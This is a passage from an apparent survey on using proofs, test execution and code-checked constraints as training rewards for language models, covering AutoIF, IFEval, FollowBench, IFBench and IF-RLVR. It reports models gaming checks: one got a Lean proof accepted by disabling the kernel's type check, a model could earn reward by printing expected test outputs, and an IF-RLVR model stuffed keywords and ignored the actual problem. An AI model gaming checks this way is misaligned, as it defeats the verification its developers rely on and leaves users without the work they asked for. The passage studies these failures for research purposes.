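Tests check a program on a sample of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A formal specification states in a precise language what the program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of an argument that the program does it. Proofs are therefore an attractive training signal for models that train on problems they set themselves.

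The specification can still omit a requirement. Suppose the list function's specification requires only that the number at the returned position be smaller than the number before it, and that the function return −1 if no such position exists. GPT-4o's faulty rewrite meets these conditions on every list. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this, because the specification doesn't require the function to return the largest such position.

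Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true or impossible to prove. The audit confirmed 398 of these mechanically. The software around the kernel can also fail. In one of Rajan's audits, a model got a Lean proof accepted by disabling the kernel's type check.

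If a model translates the task into a formal specification, the translation again depends on the model's own judgement. Proof makes it much harder for a wrong program to pass unnoticed, but someone still has to check that the specification matches the task.

### Execution as a filter and as a reward

Rejection sampling can use tests as its filter. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E-Gym, a set of software tasks whose tests fail before a bug is fixed and pass afterwards. A model fine-tuned on attempts that passed solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, 13.8 percentage points more than a model of the same size trained on an earlier set of tasks.

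A filter also keeps wrong code that its tests miss. Rajan examined 873 patches from another public training set. All had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. A model reviewed the patches that behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the task, and judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong.

Test results can also serve directly as the reward. Jain reports that DeepSWE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with test results as its only reward, solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, recommend execution as the main reward whenever reliable tests are available. The main weakness of execution rewards is that most attempts at a hard task fail, and a plain pass-or-fail reward gives a nearly correct program the same score as a hopeless one. Some systems therefore add a smaller reward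 for resembling a reference solution. Developers often have to rely on resemblance alone for code fragments that cannot run and for written summaries of code, but this can reward similar wording instead of correct meaning.

Execution can be combined with a model's judgement instead of replacing it. Jain compared two ways of choosing among 26 candidate patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. Running generated tests led to a correct choice on 43.7% of tasks, and a model that judged the patches without running anything chose correctly on 42.8%. Combining the two methods raised this to 51.0%, so they must make partly different mistakes.

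### Execution results as text for the model to read

A pass or fail verdict leaves out most of what happened when the program ran. A model can also read the error message or the failed test and revise its answer. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models at Meta to do this on competitive programming problems with public and private tests. If the program fails a public test, the model reads the result and tries again, with up to three attempts in total. The reward is 1 if the final program passes every test, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2.

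The feedback contains the expected results of the public tests, so without the private tests, a model could earn the reward by writing a program that prints those results.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved before and after training. In both columns the model writes up to three programs.

| Model | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 → 9.7 | 10.5 → 16.0 |
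| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 → 30.3 | 27.5 → 40.1 |

Before training, feedback barely helped, and the models often repeated the same program after feedback that it had failed. After training, the larger model scored about 10 points higher with feedback than with three independent attempts, so the benefit does not come just from trying again. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. Fine-tuning on attempts that ended in a correct program, filtered with the same tests, helped much less and left the scores at 10.0% and 27.2%.

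All of these tests came with the benchmark. Chen and colleagues studied models that had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, without any additional training. Each model wrote a program and ten tests, then revised the program after reading one of three kinds of feedback. Two kinds were produced after the program ran: a verdict saying only that the program was wrong, and a report giving the test input, the expected result and the actual result. The third was a trace of the values of the program's variables as it ran, with no verdict or expected result.

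The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the expanded HumanEval after two rounds. The last column comes from the study's preprint, in which Chen and colleagues also gave the models full reports from the benchmark's own tests.

| Model | No revision | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, full report | Trace | Benchmark's tests, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
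| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |

All four models did worse when given feedback from tests they had written themselves, and the full report hurt more than the pass/fail verdict alone. Feedback from the benchmark's tests improved all four, so the models could use a failure report when it was right. But GPT-4o's own tests rejected 43% of its HumanEval programs, and about three-quarters of those rejected programs were correct.

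False alarms matter less on difficult problems because fewer of the model's programs are correct in the first place. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks, GPT-4o's first program was right only 6% of the time, and about 94% of the failures its tests reported were genuine. On the medium problems, telling GPT-4o only whether its programs passed or failed its own tests raised its score from 33.1% to 40.0%.

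The trace leaves out expected results, which can be wrong, so the model has to judge from the variables whether the program does what the task requires. In the list example, GPT-4o read the trace and kept its correct program. However, the gains were small. On the expanded HumanEval, GPT-4o solved one more problem out of 164, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three fewer. On 450 LiveCodeBench problems, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

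## AutoIF: instructions, checkers and tests written by the model

A single self-written test can mislead a model. GPT-4o, for example, replaced a correct program with a wrong one because its own test was faulty. AutoIF has the model write many checkers and many tests for the same constraint and keeps the ones that mostly agree with each other. Running the code shows what each checker returns on each test, but AutoIF still relies on a majority of the model's own attempts to decide what the checker should return.

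Dong and colleagues first posted the method in June 2024 and presented an extended version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. AutoIF covers requests about the form of an answer, such as its length, its layout or the letters it may contain, because short programs can check these. The pipeline first builds a set of constraints and functions to verify them. It then attaches the constraints to users' questions and collects answers that pass the checks.

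### Writing the constraints and the functions

AutoIF starts with 36 human-written seed instructions, each with one constraint. Some are easy to check with code, such as "Use no words containing the letter 'E'". Others require judgement, such as "Answer with a sequence of puns". A language model then writes up to 100 new instructions for each seed, and the pipeline removes duplicates.

In this step, the model is prompted to write constraints on format, not style, that a Python function can easily evaluate. The prompt also lists examples to avoid, including "Incorporate a famous historical quote seamlessly into your answer". One of the 36 handwritten seeds has almost the same wording, but for a famous movie quote, so not all the seeds meet the standard set for the model.

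Next, the model writes the checkers. In response to one prompt, it writes a verification function and three tests, each pairing a sample reply with the expected verdict, true or false. Sampling the prompt repeatedly gives a pool of functions and a pool of tests for the same constraint. Since a function and its tests come from the same output, a model that misreads the constraint can easily make the same mistake in both.

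### The cross-check

The pipeline runs every function on every test. It discards functions that do not run, then applies a majority rule in both directions. Let z_ij be 1 if function i returns the expected verdict on test j, and 0 if it does not. With m functions and n tests, the pipeline keeps

$$\text{function } i \text{ if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij} > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{test } j \text{ if } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_{ij} > \frac{1}{2}$$

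If no function or no test survives, the pipeline drops the constraint.

Suppose the constraint is "under 20 characters" and the model has written three functions to check it. One is correct, one also accepts exactly 20 characters, and one counts words instead of characters. The model has also written four tests, all with correct expected verdicts. The table shows what each function returns.

| Test reply | Expected | Under 20 characters | 20 characters or fewer | Under 20 words | Functions that agree |
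|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (8 characters) | true | true | true | true | 3 of 3 |
| "Canberra, Australia" (19) | true | true | true | true | 3 of 3 |
| "Canberra, of course!" (20) | false | false | true | true | 1 of 3 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra and not Perth" (50) | false | false | false | true | 2 of 3 |
| Tests that agree | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | |

The pipeline drops the word counter because it agrees with exactly half of the tests, and the rule requires more than half. But the pipeline also drops the 20-character test, because only the correct function passes it. No other test in the table distinguishes "under 20" from "20 or fewer", so the off-by-one function survives and gets the same results as the correct one on the three remaining tests.

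The result also depends on the order of the steps, which Dong and colleagues do not specify. If a program filters the tests first, the word counter passes two of the three remaining tests and is kept. If it filters the functions first, the 20-character test is still removed, because only one of the two remaining functions passes it.

Requiring agreement removes isolated errors but not shared ones, even if the model writes more functions. Suppose each function independently has a 60% chance of wrongly accepting exactly 20 characters. The correct 20-character test then has a 35% chance of winning a majority with three functions, and about a 2% chance with 100. If the error rate is 30% instead, going from three functions to 100 raises the test's chance from 78% to almost 100%. A larger sample more reliably identifies the model's usual reading of the constraint, whether or not that reading is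 right.

Even if the 20-character test is kept, a function that is wrong only at that length will agree with most of the other tests and pass the 50% threshold. Requiring functions to pass every test would leave only the correct function in the table above, but a single wrong test would then eliminate every correct function. The same trade-off applies to methods that use model-written tests to choose between candidate programs.

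### Translating the code back into an instruction

The pipeline next checks whether each surviving function matches its instruction. The model reads the function and writes the instruction that the code appears to enforce. A smaller model, mDeBERTa, then uses natural language inference to decide whether the original instruction (the premise) implies the back-translated one (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The pipeline removes only the pairs labelled as contradictions, about 15% of the total.

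This step can catch a function that enforces something incompatible with the request, such as a minimum length instead of a maximum. It is poorly suited to catching a function that is too lenient. Any reply under 20 characters also has 20 characters or fewer, so the correct label for the off-by-one function is "implied". The correct label for the word counter is also "implied", because a reply of 19 characters can hold at most ten words, so even an inference model that made no errors would accept both functions.

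Dong and colleagues' printed examples contain errors of this sort. Two of the five functions for single constraints are correct, one that bans the letter S and one that requires exactly 20 words. The faulty ones include the check for "under twenty words" and a function for "under 50 characters" that accepts a reply of exactly 50.

The remaining function is meant to check that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares the last character of each line and tests for AAABB. The verse printed beside it, about decision trees, does not rhyme AABBA. It passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops.

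Errors also occur in the other direction. In two further examples, which combine several constraints, the sample reply fails the function printed next to it. One function requires each word to have a higher Scrabble score than the word before, but the words in the reply, "Sky Rain Wind Storm", score 10, 4, 8 and 7. Such a reply can still enter the training data because it has to pass only a majority of the functions for its constraint. The error rate for the whole dataset can't be estimated from seven examples chosen for illustration, but they show that wrong checkers got through every filter.

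### Attaching constraints to users' questions

To make complete prompts, the pipeline pairs each constraint, such as "under 20 characters", with 16 random queries from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, so one constraint can produce 128 answers. The pipeline then runs the verification functions on each answer and keeps the answers that pass more than half of the functions.

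Pairing constraints with queries at random produces some absurd requests. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request for help writing a news article, paired with a two-word limit. An answer can satisfy the limit and still be useless as an article. The model therefore reads the constraint, the query and the answer, and scores from 1 to 10 how well the answer responds to the query. The pipeline discards anything that scores below 8.

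The model scores the answer at this step, and no code runs. Only this step could reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, since the name is short enough to pass every length check. Whether it does depends on what the model knows and how strictly it scores. The scoring prompt defines a 10 as helpful and highly related to the query, and includes a warning that the answer may not be helpful because it has to obey the constraint.

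### From verdicts to training data

Dong and colleagues used the results in three ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on the answers that passed all the filters. Another was offline DPO, which used preference pairs made from answers the supervisor had already written. The preferred answer had to pass more than half of the functions, and the rejected one had to fail them all. Answers that passed some functions but no more than half were not used.

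The sample replies inside the tests supply more offline preference pairs. A reply that most functions accept becomes the preferred response to the constraint alone, and one that they all reject becomes the rejected response. Dong and colleagues call the score used to sort the replies an "accuracy rate", but it has to mean the share of functions that return true, because a correct test can contain a reply that ought to fail, and the model should not be trained to prefer that reply.

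For online DPO, after supervised fine-tuning, the model being trained generates several responses to each training prompt. The functions score the responses, and the same thresholds turn them into pairs. The model trains on these pairs and then writes a new set of responses. The constraints and functions don't change between rounds.

A mistake in the cross-check carries over into these pairs. The next table shows the thresholds applied to four replies about the capital of Australia. In the middle column, the correct function and the off-by-one function remain after the cross-check. The last column adds the word counter, which would also remain if the pipeline had filtered the tests first.

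| Reply | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | passes 2 of 2, preferred | passes 3 of 3, preferred |
| "Sydney" | passes 2 of 2, preferred | passes 3 of 3, preferred |
| "Canberra, of course!" (20 characters) | passes 1 of 2, unused | passes 2 of 3, preferred |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." (37 characters) | passes 0 of 2, rejected | passes 1 of 3, unused |

With two functions, the correct one blocks the 20-character reply, so the surviving error does no harm here. With three, the two faulty functions outvote the correct one. The pipeline then trains the model to prefer a reply that breaks the limit and can no longer use the 37-character sentence as an example of failure.

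"Sydney" is a preferred reply in both columns. The description of the online rounds includes no new fit score, so the functions alone determine which reply is preferred. A pair could therefore train the model to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one.

### IFEval and FollowBench

Dong and colleagues measured the results mainly on two benchmarks. One is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts from Google, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each prompt contains one or more of 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs or a ban on a certain word or on commas. They attached one to three random constraints to a base request, used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked every prompt by hand.

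IFEval has four scores. The prompt-level score counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets all its constraints, while the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately. An answer that meets two constraints out of three gets 0 at the prompt level and two-thirds at the instruction level.

Each score comes in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the answer as written, which can unfairly fail an answer over its formatting. If a user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent an exact match. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the answer, one for each combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes.

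Loose scoring can also accept wrong answers. Suppose the limit is 20 words and a model writes "Sure, here is the answer:" on one line, followed by 18 words. The reply has 23 words, but it passes because loose scoring also checks the reply without its first line. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers requests that code often cannot check. It contains 820 instructions from more than 50 kinds of language task. It starts from a plain request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, one request is to explain how the US states got their names. The first added constraint is to answer in the style of Shakespeare, and the second is to add a touch of humour. Other constraints concern content, format, the user's situation, or a pattern set by examples.

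Programs check the closed-ended tasks. For the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half of the benchmark, GPT-4 acts as judge. It sees each stage through which the instruction grew, which helps it to identify the separate constraints. For m instructions with n constraints each, let s_ij be 1 if the answer to instruction i satisfies constraint j. The benchmark then has a hard and a soft satisfaction rate:

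$$\text{HSR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

An answer that meets four of five constraints contributes 0 to the hard rate and 0.8 to the soft rate. Dong and colleagues report the soft rate.

Both benchmarks remain in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports them alongside IFBench, a harder test with 58 types of code-checkable constraint. The paper uses GPT-4o-mini as the FollowBench judge, so its FollowBench scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

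### The 2024 results

Dong and colleagues tested self-alignment on two large models, Qwen2-72B and LLaMA3-70B. Their main result was on IFEval's loose instruction-level score, the most lenient of the benchmark's four scores. LLaMA3-70B started at 88.8% and became the first model to exceed 90%.

| IFEval score | Qwen2-72B, before and after | LLaMA3-70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 77.1 → 80.2 | 77.8 → 80.2 |
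| Prompt level, loose | 80.4 → 82.3 | 83.8 → 85.6 |
| Instruction level, strict | 84.4 → 86.1 | 84.2 → 86.7 |
| Instruction level, loose | 86.9 → 88.0 | 88.8 → 90.4 |

The improvements are consistent but small. Qwen2-72B's gain of 1.9 points on the loose prompt-level score is about ten of the 541 prompts. Dong and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds but did not report how much the runs varied.

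Scores on FollowBench rose more, by 4.6 points for Qwen2-72B and 5.6 for LLaMA3-70B. This result is more interesting for self-alignment because many of FollowBench's constraints have no verification function. Qwen2-72B gained 6.0 points on instructions with one constraint, 3.2 to 3.5 on those with two to four, and 6.5 on those with five, so the gains did not shrink steadily as instructions became more complex. Qwen2-72B still averaged 67.5%, against 77.9% for GPT-4.

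Training on narrow constraints showed no sign of damaging the large models' other abilities. Qwen2-72B's scores rose slightly on two collections of exam questions, on grade-school mathematics and on HumanEval. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the real user queries in the training data.

Dong and colleagues report the same IFEval and FollowBench figures in the July 2024 and conference versions, but they attribute the best result, LLaMA3-70B's 90.4%, to online DPO in the July version and to supervised fine-tuning alone in the conference version. If the later attribution is right, the result involved no training on the model's failures. The conference version also replaces some of a comparison model's scores on general benchmarks, which in the July version were identical to a different model's.

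According to the July version of the paper, the Qwen team had already used AutoIF to train the public Qwen2-Instruct models, which were released before the paper appeared. Dong and colleagues therefore started from an earlier internal version of the models, which outsiders cannot easily use to repeat the experiment.

### Smaller models and stronger supervisors

The table shows the distillation results for Qwen2-7B at each stage of training. The model started at 43.6% on IFEval's loose prompt-level score and 52.3% on FollowBench.

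| Training of Qwen2-7B | IFEval, data from Qwen2-72B | IFEval, data from GPT-4 | FollowBench, data from Qwen2-72B | FollowBench, data from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| SFT and offline DPO | 44.7 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT and online DPO | 46.6 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 55.7 |

Students supervised by GPT-4 scored higher on IFEval than those supervised by Qwen2-72B, and much of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the student copies the supervisor's answers. Online DPO then added 6.6 points with GPT-4's checkers and 2.1 with Qwen2-72B's. In that stage the student writes its own answers, so the supervisor contributes only the prompts and the checkers that score the answers. GPT-4 may therefore have written better checkers as well as better answers, although it also supplied more prompts and its student started the stage with a higher score.

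Better instruction following alone does not explain GPT-4's advantage. Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 76.9% on the strict prompt-level score in late 2023, almost the same as Qwen2-72B's 77.1% before AutoIF. GPT-4 was much better at programming, scoring 87.5% on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, compared with 73.9% for Qwen2-72B.

Dong and colleagues argue that a supervisor's coding skill strongly affects the quality of the data and of the trained model. They give these figures for three supervisors:

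| Supervisor | MBPP score | Samples before filtering | Share with a high fit score | SFT samples kept | DPO pairs | IFEval score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 70.4 | 85,000 | 26% | 15,000 | 6,000 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73.9 | 123,000 | 28% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.5 | 210,000 | 34% | 25,000 | 15,000 | 59.3 |

The three supervisors rank in the same order on coding, fit scores and final results. However, the last column appears to mix different students and training methods. Its first figure matches LLaMA3-8B after online DPO, and the other two match Qwen2-7B after offline DPO. LLaMA3-8B started at only 26.1%, so its gain of 17.0 points was the largest of the three, even though its supervisor was the weakest at coding. Only Qwen2-72B and GPT-4 are compared on the same student, and two supervisors are too few to separate the effect of coding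 skill from that of GPT-4's other strengths.

Most of LLaMA3-8B's gain on FollowBench probably came from learning to respond to users at all. It was a base model, trained to predict text but not yet to answer requests. Ordinary ShareGPT conversations alone raised its score from 11.6% to 38.1%, and AutoIF with online DPO raised it to 49.9%. On IFEval, ShareGPT data barely helped LLaMA3-8B and lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 10 points, so more fine-tuning on chat data cannot explain the IFEval gains.

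An experiment in the conference version complicates the argument about strong supervisors. Dong and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to supervise Qwen2-7B, which then reached 46.0% on IFEval, compared with 44.5% after supervised fine-tuning on data from the 72-billion-parameter model and 46.6% after online DPO. Its FollowBench score rose by only 0.7 points, to 53.0%. A small model could evidently write useful checks for simple constraints, and a supervisor 24 times larger added little on IFEval.

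The conference version also tests Qwen2-7B on three more general benchmarks. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot queries, rose from 11.9% to 18.6% after online DPO. It gained 3.5 points on InfoBench, which breaks complex instructions into separate questions, and 0.19 points on MT-Bench, from a starting score of 8.12. These results support the FollowBench finding that the training also helps with requests that code cannot check. They provide less evidence about individual kinds of constraint, and a model can do well on familiar kinds but fail on new ones.

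### What the filters contributed

The filters discard most of what the model writes. Qwen2-72B produced 123,000 samples, of which 10,000, or about 8%, became fine-tuning data. The filters kept 18% of LLaMA3-70B's data but only 12% of GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was the best of these models at programming. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the remaining data are good, as the printed examples show.

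Dong and colleagues provide better evidence by removing the filters one at a time, using Qwen2-7B with online DPO and data from Qwen2-72B. The table shows how many points performance fell after each removal.

| Filter removed | IFEval, prompt level, loose | IFEval, instruction level, loose | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Fit score | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.3 |
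| Cross-check of functions and tests | −1.6 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| All of them | −2.2 | −3.8 | −2.6 |

The cross-check mattered most, though only slightly more than the fit score, which relies entirely on the model's judgement. Without filters, the model would have scored 44.4% on IFEval's loose prompt-level measure, compared with 43.6% before training and 46.6% with the full pipeline. The filters therefore account for 2.2 of the 3.0 points gained. On FollowBench they account for 2.6 of 4.3 points, so unfiltered data produced a larger share of the gain there than on IFEval.

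The filters were probably catching many of the same bad samples. Removing them one at a time lowered the prompt-level score by a combined 3.8 points, but removing them all, as in the last row, lowered it by only 2.2. Dong and colleagues instead interpret the last row as a sign that the filters reinforce each other. Some of these differences are tiny, since 0.8 points is about four IFEval prompts.

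In another experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the 50% thresholds. Raising the pass rate required in the cross-check left less data but steadily improved the trained model. Performance peaked when answers to users' queries had to pass 80% of the functions, and fell when they had to pass all of them. If some functions are wrong, requiring answers to pass every function discards good answers along with bad ones.

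*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting small, high-quality subsets of training data. The subsets helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on IFEval. The paper concludes that following instructions depends more on broad coverage than on quality. The apparent conflict with the results above disappears if "quality" means different things in the two cases. A general selection method may throw out the only examples of an unusual constraint, while AutoIF's thresholds remove examples in which the answer may not match the constraint. The drop at 100% in Dong and colleagues' experiment also shows that strict filtering can hurt performance.

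Finally, the gains could have come from test questions leaking into the training data. Dong and colleagues searched the data for runs of words shared with the tests and had a chatbot look for rephrased test items. The chatbot flagged two IFEval items in the data from Qwen2-72B and none in the data from LLaMA3-70B or GPT-4. The rate of shared wording was lower than in ordinary ShareGPT data. Memorised prompts are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the gains could still come from training on the same types of constraint. The seed list includes instructions to use bullet points and to write an exact number of words, and IFEval tests both.

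### How much of the supervision is self-generated

The table lists who or what supplies each part of AutoIF.

| Part of the pipeline | Source |
|---|---|
| 36 seed constraints, prompts and thresholds | People |
| New constraints, functions and tests | The supervising model |
| Results of running the functions | Python interpreter |
| Description of what each function does | The supervising model |
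| Detection of contradictions | mDeBERTa, a separate model |
| Questions to answer | ShareGPT users |
| Answers for SFT and offline DPO | The supervising model |
| Answers for online DPO | The model in training |
| Fit scores | The supervising model |

People write only a few dozen seed instructions to start the process, and nobody labels individual answers. They still influence the constraints, since the seeds determine which kinds the model imitates and the prompt specifies which kinds to avoid. The user queries may matter even more, because they tie the artificial constraints to things people really ask. No experiment replaces them with queries written by the model, so their contribution is unknown.

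Self-alignment also starts from a capable model. Qwen2-72B and LLaMA3-70B were instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had already trained to answer requests. In an additional experiment that the conference version describes as self-alignment, the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B supervised its own base model, whose IFEval score rose from 26.1% to 37.7%. This is closer to distillation because the supervisor had extra training that the base model lacked, although the two share an architecture and an origin.

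Dong and colleagues criticise earlier methods that imitate models such as GPT-4, because imitation limits the student to the teacher's abilities and the teacher makes mistakes. Yet Cao and colleagues class strong-to-weak distillation as behaviour imitation too. By that definition, Qwen2-7B's 15.9-point gain on IFEval from GPT-4's data came at least partly from imitation, with code checks filtering the data.

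The self-alignment gains are modest but do not depend on a stronger teacher. These results also have the fewest controls. Dong and colleagues removed the filters only when Qwen2-72B supervised Qwen2-7B, so they did not measure how much a large model gains from checks on its own data rather than from training on more of its own answers. The online rounds produce new answers, but the trained model never writes new constraints or checking functions, so the experiments cannot show whether it also becomes better at writing checks.

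## Where code checks fall short in instruction following

AutoIF trains models on constraints that a short program can check, and IFEval tests many of the same types. A model could score higher on IFEval because it follows instructions better in general, or only because it was trained on these types. A program that counts words can't check whether the words answer the question. Nobody can write a program that reliably checks some requests, such as one for a friendlier tone.

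### New kinds of constraint

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this skill extends to unfamiliar constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks. One type requires two statements for every question, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The requests come from real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

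Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. The low scores on IFBench alone don't prove this, because the researchers also chose its constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 more constraints that appear in neither benchmark, and functions to verify them. In a method they call IF-RLVR, they attached these and IFEval's 25 to ordinary requests and trained models with GRPO, rewarding an answer for each constraint it met.

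The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B. IF-RLVR started from the version in the first row, which had completed DPO but not Tülu's own reinforcement learning stage.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Finished Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO and IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

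The paper's introduction lists an IFBench score of 45.9 after IF-RLVR, but its results tables list 44.6. Either way, IF-RLVR improved both instruction-following scores far more than Tülu's original reinforcement learning stage, which had also rewarded the model for satisfying constraints checked by code.

Variety accounts for some of the difference. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFBench never combines more than two. The range of numbers used in the constraints also mattered. In one experiment, the training prompts used sentence limits between 20 and 40, while the test used limits between 1 and 20. Models trained on mismatched ranges like these did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's ranges. Ranges wider than the test's worked as well as matching ones, and often better.

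Some skills transferred more easily than others. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of the training data lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out capitalization constraints made almost no difference. On IFBench, accuracy on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but accuracy on constraints about sentences reached only 36.7%.

The choice of training rule also matters. AutoIF turns the results of its code checks into DPO pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, using the same starting model, prompts and checking functions. With GRPO the model scored 89.7% on IFEval, against 79.7% with DPO, but the IFBench scores were close, at 30.6% and 29.3%. One problem with pairs is that some model has to write a fully correct answer first. The five models that supplied answers managed this on only 6% to 26% of prompts, mostly the same easy ones. The comparison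 does not cover AutoIF's online rounds, in which the model in training writes the answers itself.

People wrote all 29 of the new training constraints, so the experiments show that variety helps but not that a model can generate enough of it itself.

Frontier models have improved on IFBench since 2025, but unevenly. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, with 83.3%. The top score in May was 82.9%, according to Ai2 (2026), which developed the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% that month, and the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that laboratories put more of their post-training effort into coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following.

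### Obeying the constraint at the expense of the task

Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. A readable recipe has to repeat words such as "the" and "add", so a model must either break the rule or write a recipe that is hard to read. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models put the recipe ahead of the rule, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to do the reverse.

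After IF-RLVR, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges how well answers complete ordinary requests. That is a loss of more than a third, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the remaining request. It gave higher ratings to the answers written before IF-RLVR. Unlike the AlpacaEval result, this comparison is a little unfair, because even the best possible tiramisu recipe without repeated words would look poor to a judge who had not seen the rule.

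In an extreme case, the request was a pricing problem about a flower shop. The constraints required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never attempted the problem, whose answer is a price cut of 19.6 yuan. A program could have checked that number, but the reward covered only the constraints.

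As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model, which scores how good an answer is overall. If V is the reward from the code checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it is about the average score that the reward model gives.

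Suppose an answer that meets the no-repetition rule gets a V of 1. A decent recipe that obeys the rule then gets a reward of 2, a list of unrelated words gets 0.5, and an excellent recipe that repeats a word gets 0, so the word list scores higher than the excellent recipe. Whether GRPO reinforces the list depends on the other answers in the group. With rewards of 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the list is below the average of 0.625 and becomes less likely. If no answer in the group is a recipe that obeys the rule, the rewards might be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the list becomes more likely because it is above average.

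With the combined reward, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFEval reached only 86.1 and IFBench only 30. On IFBench, the model kept less than a quarter of the earlier 19-point gain, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the instruction-following scores as slightly lower than with code checks alone. The preference reward may not be the only cause of the drop, since this run also used 8 answers per prompt instead of 16.

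AutoIF's online rounds, which use no fit score, have the same weakness as IF-RLVR without the preference reward.

### Requirements that no program can decide

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into hard ones, which simple code can check, and soft ones, which require understanding meaning. It counts only length, format and keyword constraints as hard, and everything else, including style and content, as soft.

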